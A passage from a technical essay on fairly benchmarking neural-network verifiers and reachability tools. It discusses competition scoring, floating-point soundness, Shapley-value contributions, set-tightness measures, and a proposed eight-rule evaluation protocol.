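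This rule protects sound verifiers from penalties, but two contradictory answers can both earn full points. At c = 2.00005, one tool could prove robustness while another returned the input (1, 0) as a counterexample, where class B trails by 0.00005. Each would get 10 points, although only the proof is correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise because their reference run is also subject to rounding.

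A proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers reason with exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds at every step. Of the 12 tools that entered in 2021, Bak and colleagues list only ERAN as fully accounting for rounding outside its linear-programming solver. They say that accounting for rounding can take up to 64 times as long as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers guarantee correct handling of rounding only when their tool runs on ordinary processors. An UNSAT answer earns 10 points whether or not the tool accounts for rounding, and in 2021 the extra run time could have made ERAN miss the time bonus.

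## What a fair benchmark should record

To interpret a run time, a reader has to know which question the tool answered and for which inputs, and what happened on the problems it failed to solve. Existing comparisons record much of this. Some measure how much each verifier adds to the others, and some comparisons of tools that compute reachable sets for control systems publish the sizes of the sets next to the run times.

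### How much each verifier adds

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for the small colour images of CIFAR-10. For each network, they tested robustness on 100 images when every pixel could change by up to 0.012, with a limit of one hour per image. They kept each tool's default settings, as most users would. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

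Five of the tools ran on a single CPU core and three on a GPU. König and colleagues analysed the two groups separately as well as together, because there is no obvious way to convert CPU time into GPU time. A machine with 32 cores can run a CPU tool on 32 questions at once, while a GPU tool uses the whole card for one question, and GPUs usually cost more.

The number of questions a tool solves and its average run time describe the tool in isolation. König and colleagues added two measures of what it contributes to a collection of tools. Let s(V) be the number of questions that at least one tool in the collection V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is

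s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of questions that only v solves. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Add the tools to the collection one at a time, and count how many new questions v solves when it joins. The average of this count over all possible orders is the Shapley value of v.

Suppose tool A solves eight questions and tool B solves five, including four that A also solves. Together they solve nine.

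| Tool | Added when it joins first | Added when it joins second (marginal contribution) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to nine, the number of questions the two tools solve between them. A question that only one tool solves adds 1 to that tool's value, and a question that both solve adds 1/2 to each. With more tools, a question that k of them solve adds 1/k to the value of each of those k tools, so the values can be calculated without going through every order in which the tools could be added.

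Adding an exact copy of tool A to the study lowers A's marginal contribution from 4 to 0 and its Shapley value from 6 to about 3.3, although A still solves the same eight questions. Both measures therefore depend on which other tools the study includes.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives the absolute numbers for 2,500 questions about digit classifiers with ReLU units. The averages cover only the 1,913 questions that at least one CPU tool solved. If a tool did not solve one of these, the question counts as 3,600 seconds in that tool's average. Subtracting that time gives the last column, the average on the questions that the tool solved.

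| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average time (s) | Average on solved questions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 263 | 52 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 389 | 98 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 1,801 | 162 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 1,964 | 7 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 3,241 | 1,682 |

Neurify has the largest marginal contribution, even though it solved fewer than half as many questions as VeriNet, which solved the most and has the smallest. Neurify needed only about 7 seconds on the questions it solved. König notes that most of its failures involve networks whose input format it doesn't accept, so its overall average of 1,964 seconds mainly reflects compatibility rather than speed.

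On the colour images, Neurify came first with 915 solved questions, VeriNet solved 841, and nnenum only 76. The kind of answer may explain part of the change. Of the 972 questions that some CPU tool solved, 946 had counterexamples, compared with 169 of the 1,913 for digits. The digit results therefore mostly measure proofs and the colour results mostly measure the search for counterexamples. (The split is approximate, because some tools don't return counterexamples by default and König labelled the affected questions UNSAT.)

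König and colleagues conclude that no verifier dominates and that the best ones complement one another strongly. The first conclusion has better support. With ReLU networks, on both digits and colour images, the best CPU tool and the best GPU tool each solved 94 to 99 per cent of the questions their whole group solved, so the other tools added little. But the best tool was different in each case. Among the GPU tools, α,β-CROWN led on digits, although its marginal contribution there was 0. On colour images it solved 1,828 questions, while BaDNB, part of the OVAL framework, solved 2,332.

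Choosing the right tool helped more than combining tools. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 questions with half an hour each per colour image, while Neurify alone solved 915 with the full hour. The tools have changed since these experiments, so the results are more useful for deciding how to measure verifiers than for choosing one today.

### Run times next to sets

The yearly ARCH competition compares tools that compute reachable sets for systems that change over time. One category covers physical systems controlled by a neural network, such as a quadrotor or a car with cruise control. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on 12 benchmarks, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on the same 12. Both reports list a result and a run time for each problem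 and plot the computed sets. All the tools ran on the same server, and neither report ranks them.

The 2026 results for two of the harder problems show why the result has to stand next to the time.

| Tool | Quadrotor | Double pendulum, less robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 33.4 s | unknown, 5.6 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 3,465.8 s | verified, 67.3 s |
| JuliaReach | unknown, 9.5 s | verified, 824.7 s |

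On both problems, the fastest tool is the one that didn't reach a verdict. JuliaReach took 824.7 seconds, down from 2,399 seconds a year earlier on the same hardware. Its developers had since rewritten the underlying libraries, so much of the earlier time was due to the software rather than the problem.

The tools don't always solve the same problem. One of them, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, while the others update its output at fixed intervals. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation in 0.03 seconds and the other three tools proved the system safe, but these results can both be right because the models differ. CORA's table marks the cart-pole problem as verified, but for a smaller set of starting states. Each side of the set is 40 per cent of its original length, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume in four dimensions.

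The plots give some idea of how tight the sets are, but only in a few coordinates. For example, the quadrotor has 12 state variables, and CORA's plot shows altitude against time.

Li, Braught and colleagues (*Verse*, 2026) instead report a number when they compare Verse, their tool for systems with several vehicles, with CORA and JuliaReach. They put the smallest box with axis-parallel sides around the final set, add up the lengths of its sides, and divide by the same sum for the initial set. They chose this measure because it can be computed without further approximation from each format the three tools use to store sets: boxes, zonotopes, or polynomials with an error interval.

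| Benchmark | Verse: time (s) | Verse: size | CORA: time (s) | CORA: size | JuliaReach: time (s) | JuliaReach: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme model | 0.86 | 0.028 | 154.0 | 0.100 | 13.4 | 0.051 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.63 | 1.075 | 296.8 | 0.498 | 8.4 | 1.006 |
| Gearbox | 10.6 | 1,915 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 9.7 | 2.18 |

On the enzyme model, Verse is faster than CORA and JuliaReach and returns the smallest set, so it is clearly the best of the three. On the oscillators, it is about 470 times faster than CORA but its set is twice as large, so the better choice depends on how tight the set has to be. On the gearbox, Verse is the slowest, though only slightly slower than JuliaReach. Its set is also more than a hundred times larger than CORA's, which a comparison of run times alone would miss.

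### Why size can mislead

Volume is often an impractical measure, though it may seem more natural than the sides of a box. The volume of a zonotope in n dimensions is a sum with one term for each choice of n direction vectors, so 100 direction vectors and ten outputs give about 17 trillion terms. Volume also exaggerates small errors in high dimensions. For example, a set that is 10 per cent too wide in each of ten outputs has 2.6 times the correct volume. Another limitation is that any flat set has zero volume, however long it is.

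The box is easy to compute, but its sides may have different units, such as metres and metres per second. If they do, adding them up makes the ratio depend on the choice of units. This matters less for a classifier, because its scores share a scale.

The box measure also shares volume's weakness, because a set that is larger by either measure can still prove more about a particular property. The table adds the box measure to the areas and margin bounds of four sets from the example network.

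| Set for (h1, h2) | Area | Sum of box sides | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triangle | 2 | 4 | c − 2 |
| Interval square | 4 | 4 | c − 4 |
| DeepZ zonotope | 7 | 6 | c − 3 |
| RsO's diamond | 8 | 8 | c − 2 |

The triangle and the square have the same box, although the square's margin bound is worse by 2. The diamond ranks last on both measures, but for this property it is as good as the exact set.

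A benchmark should therefore measure each set in the direction that the property depends on. For robustness, this means recording the lower bound on the smallest margin. If the true minimum is unknown, the benchmark can compare this bound with the lowest margin that an attack or an inner set has found, which is an upper bound on the minimum. A general measure such as the box is still useful for people who don't yet know which property they will check.

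Li and colleagues use a property-specific measure in a second experiment, where cars brake in a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. With four cars, Verse took 21.5 seconds to guarantee a gap of at least 4.26 metres, and JuliaReach took 446.8 seconds to guarantee at least 11.97 metres. Both tools reported "safe", but if the rule had required 5 metres, only JuliaReach's bound would have been enough to prove it.

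A benchmark can also fix the tightness and compare only the times. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) does this for a chemical reaction with three concentrations. The concentrations always add up to 1, so any width in the computed range of their sum is error. The benchmark requires a width below 0.00001. In the first of three cases, JuliaReach took 25 seconds, Ariadne 111, CORA 151 and DynIbex 831.

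Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because JuliaReach computed a range more than 600 times narrower than required. It might have been even faster with looser settings. The theorem prover KeYmaera X needed only 0.2 seconds, using one symbolic proof for all three cases. Someone who only wants to know about the sum may not need to compute a reachable set.

### A protocol

A fair comparison of attacks, verifiers and set-returning methods could follow eight rules.

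1. Group methods by the question they answer, and state the exact input set. Verdicts belong in one table and sets in another. An attack can appear in the verdict table, but it gets credit only for counterexamples. A set-returning method can appear in both, with a version that stops at the verdict in the first. A result for a smaller input set, like CORA's for the cart-pole, needs its own row.

2. Count proofs, counterexamples, unknowns, timeouts, errors and unsupported problems separately. Otherwise an incompatible file format looks like a slow algorithm, as with Neurify. Wrong answers need their own column too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the percentages of correct and incorrect verdicts for each category of problem.

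3. Time the attack and the proof separately. On a vulnerable input, the total may consist entirely of the attack. The time should also include the search for a starting point. JuliaReach showed in 0.4 seconds that one pendulum controller is unsafe, but its developers chose the starting point, so this is the time to confirm a violation, not to find one.

4. For sets, plot tightness against run time for several settings. If one tool's curve is better everywhere, it wins. If the curves cross, readers can choose the tool that is faster at the tightness they need. Inner and outer sets need separate plots, because a larger inner set is better and a larger outer set usually isn't.

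5. Give the time to build a set and the time to ask it one question. Readers can then work out the break-even point for their own number of questions. For a digit classifier, a sensible minimum is to report the total for one rival class and for all nine.

6. State each attack's budget, including the number of steps and restarts, the step size, the loss and the number of passes through the network. Without these, nobody can tell whether a failed attack was thorough.

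7. Include problems with known answers, both robust and not robust. Competitors' tools are otherwise the only check on a false proof.

8. Fix the time limit in advance, and plot how many problems each tool has solved at every moment up to it. Compare average times only on problems that both tools solved. König and colleagues plot such curves, and on colour images MN-BaB solved many problems sooner than the other GPU tools, although BaDNB solved more by the end.

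Problems with known answers take the most new work. SoundnessBench supplies vulnerable inputs with hidden counterexamples. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build the other kind, networks whose robustness follows from a short proof. One of their constructions uses the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If every input coordinate first passes through such a function, the whole perturbation set collapses to one point. Any network attached behind it then has a constant output, however large it is.

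Another construction computes the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and sets ε just below it. In the example network with c = 3, setting ε to 0.999 times that distance leaves a smallest margin of only 0.003.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust problems. Several tools, mostly because of numerical tolerances, reported counterexamples that can't exist. On the 31 problems built from exact distances, PyRAT had the lowest average time, 98.9 seconds, but only 19 correct answers. NeuralSAT averaged 126.9 seconds and got 27 right. The time limit was 600 seconds, so if PyRAT had timed out on the other 12 problems, its average would have been at least 232 seconds. At least seven of the 12 runs must therefore have ended early, with a wrong answer, an "unknown" or an error, and these failures lowered its average.

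A program that always printed "robust" would have scored 225 out of 225. In a separate test with ε above the exact distance, Troxell and colleagues found a bug that made a popular verifier report "robust" for networks with counterexamples. They worked with the verifier's developers to fix it. A benchmark that mixes problems where the network is robust with problems that have counterexamples can catch both a bug like this and a tool that guesses.

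Troxell and colleagues also measure features of each problem that help explain timeouts, such as the share of undecided ReLUs and how much of the margin is lost to interval arithmetic. In an older benchmark of digit classifiers, the last 16 problems have a far larger interval loss than the rest. Timeouts on those problems probably come from loose bounds, so a developer would know to tighten the bounds first.

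### The columns missing from the 2020 study

Under the protocol, Kopetzki and Günnemann would need two tables for their results, with some additional columns.

| Table | Additional column | What it would tell the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Input set given to each tool | whether rivals had to verify a larger set on free shapes |
| Verdicts | Undecided inputs | how often RsO and RsU both failed to settle an input |
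| Verdicts | Counterexamples checked on the network | whether a "not robust" answer comes with a usable input |
| Verdicts | Time to verdict | how fast RsO and RsU are when they stop early |
| Verdicts | PGD steps, restarts and step size | whether PGD had a reasonable budget |
| Sets | Margin bounds from RsO and from RsU | how far either set can be from the exact one |
| Sets | Limits A and B, and number of zonotopes | how much tightness each setting buys |
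| Sets | Time to build, and time per margin | when reusing the set pays off |

DeepZono would appear in both tables and PGD only in the first.

For the iris flowers at ε = 0.02, RsO alone was enough to reach every verdict, so the time to a verdict was at most 0.58 milliseconds. Computing both sets took 2.98 milliseconds, about five times as long. The time to a verdict could be compared with a verifier's time without the bias that Kopetzki and Günnemann describe.

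Most of the additional columns would have needed little or no extra computation. The robustness scores already contain the margin bounds, and the attack settings and the limits on the number of zonotopes were in the code. Only the early-stopping versions and the checked counterexamples would have required new code.

### What the protocol costs

Measuring tightness at five settings requires five runs of each set-returning method, and timing a tool with and without its extra output requires two. Ladner and colleagues cap the total of the time limits in each benchmark at six hours, so a tool can need up to 144 hours for 24 benchmarks, and a second run would double that. This is practical for a competition on rented machines. A study as large as König's, which already took 16 years of processor time, would need much more computation and might have to use a random sample of the problems.

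A table with many columns is also harder to read and easier to misuse. Almost every developer could find a column in which their tool comes first and quote only that one.

A single ranking avoids this problem if the organisers fix the rules before anyone sees the results. It gives developers a clear target and newcomers a tool to try first. König and colleagues point out that state-of-the-art performance had been claimed for several methods that had not been compared directly, and a competition makes such claims much harder to defend. Without a ranking, readers have to weigh the results themselves, and many of them know less about the tools than the organisers do.

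Ranking tools makes more sense the more similar their outputs are. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear systems (2026) does not rank tools and gives the diversity of problems as the reason. In VNN-COMP, every tool has to return one of the same few answers, so adding up points is reasonable. The weights are still a choice, but the organisers publish the results for each problem, so anyone who prefers other weights can calculate a different ranking.

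Sets don't fit into such a ranking, because someone would have to decide how many points a set is worth compared with a verdict. An engineer who will ask a hundred questions about one region of inputs would value a set highly, while someone who checks each image once would give it almost no value.
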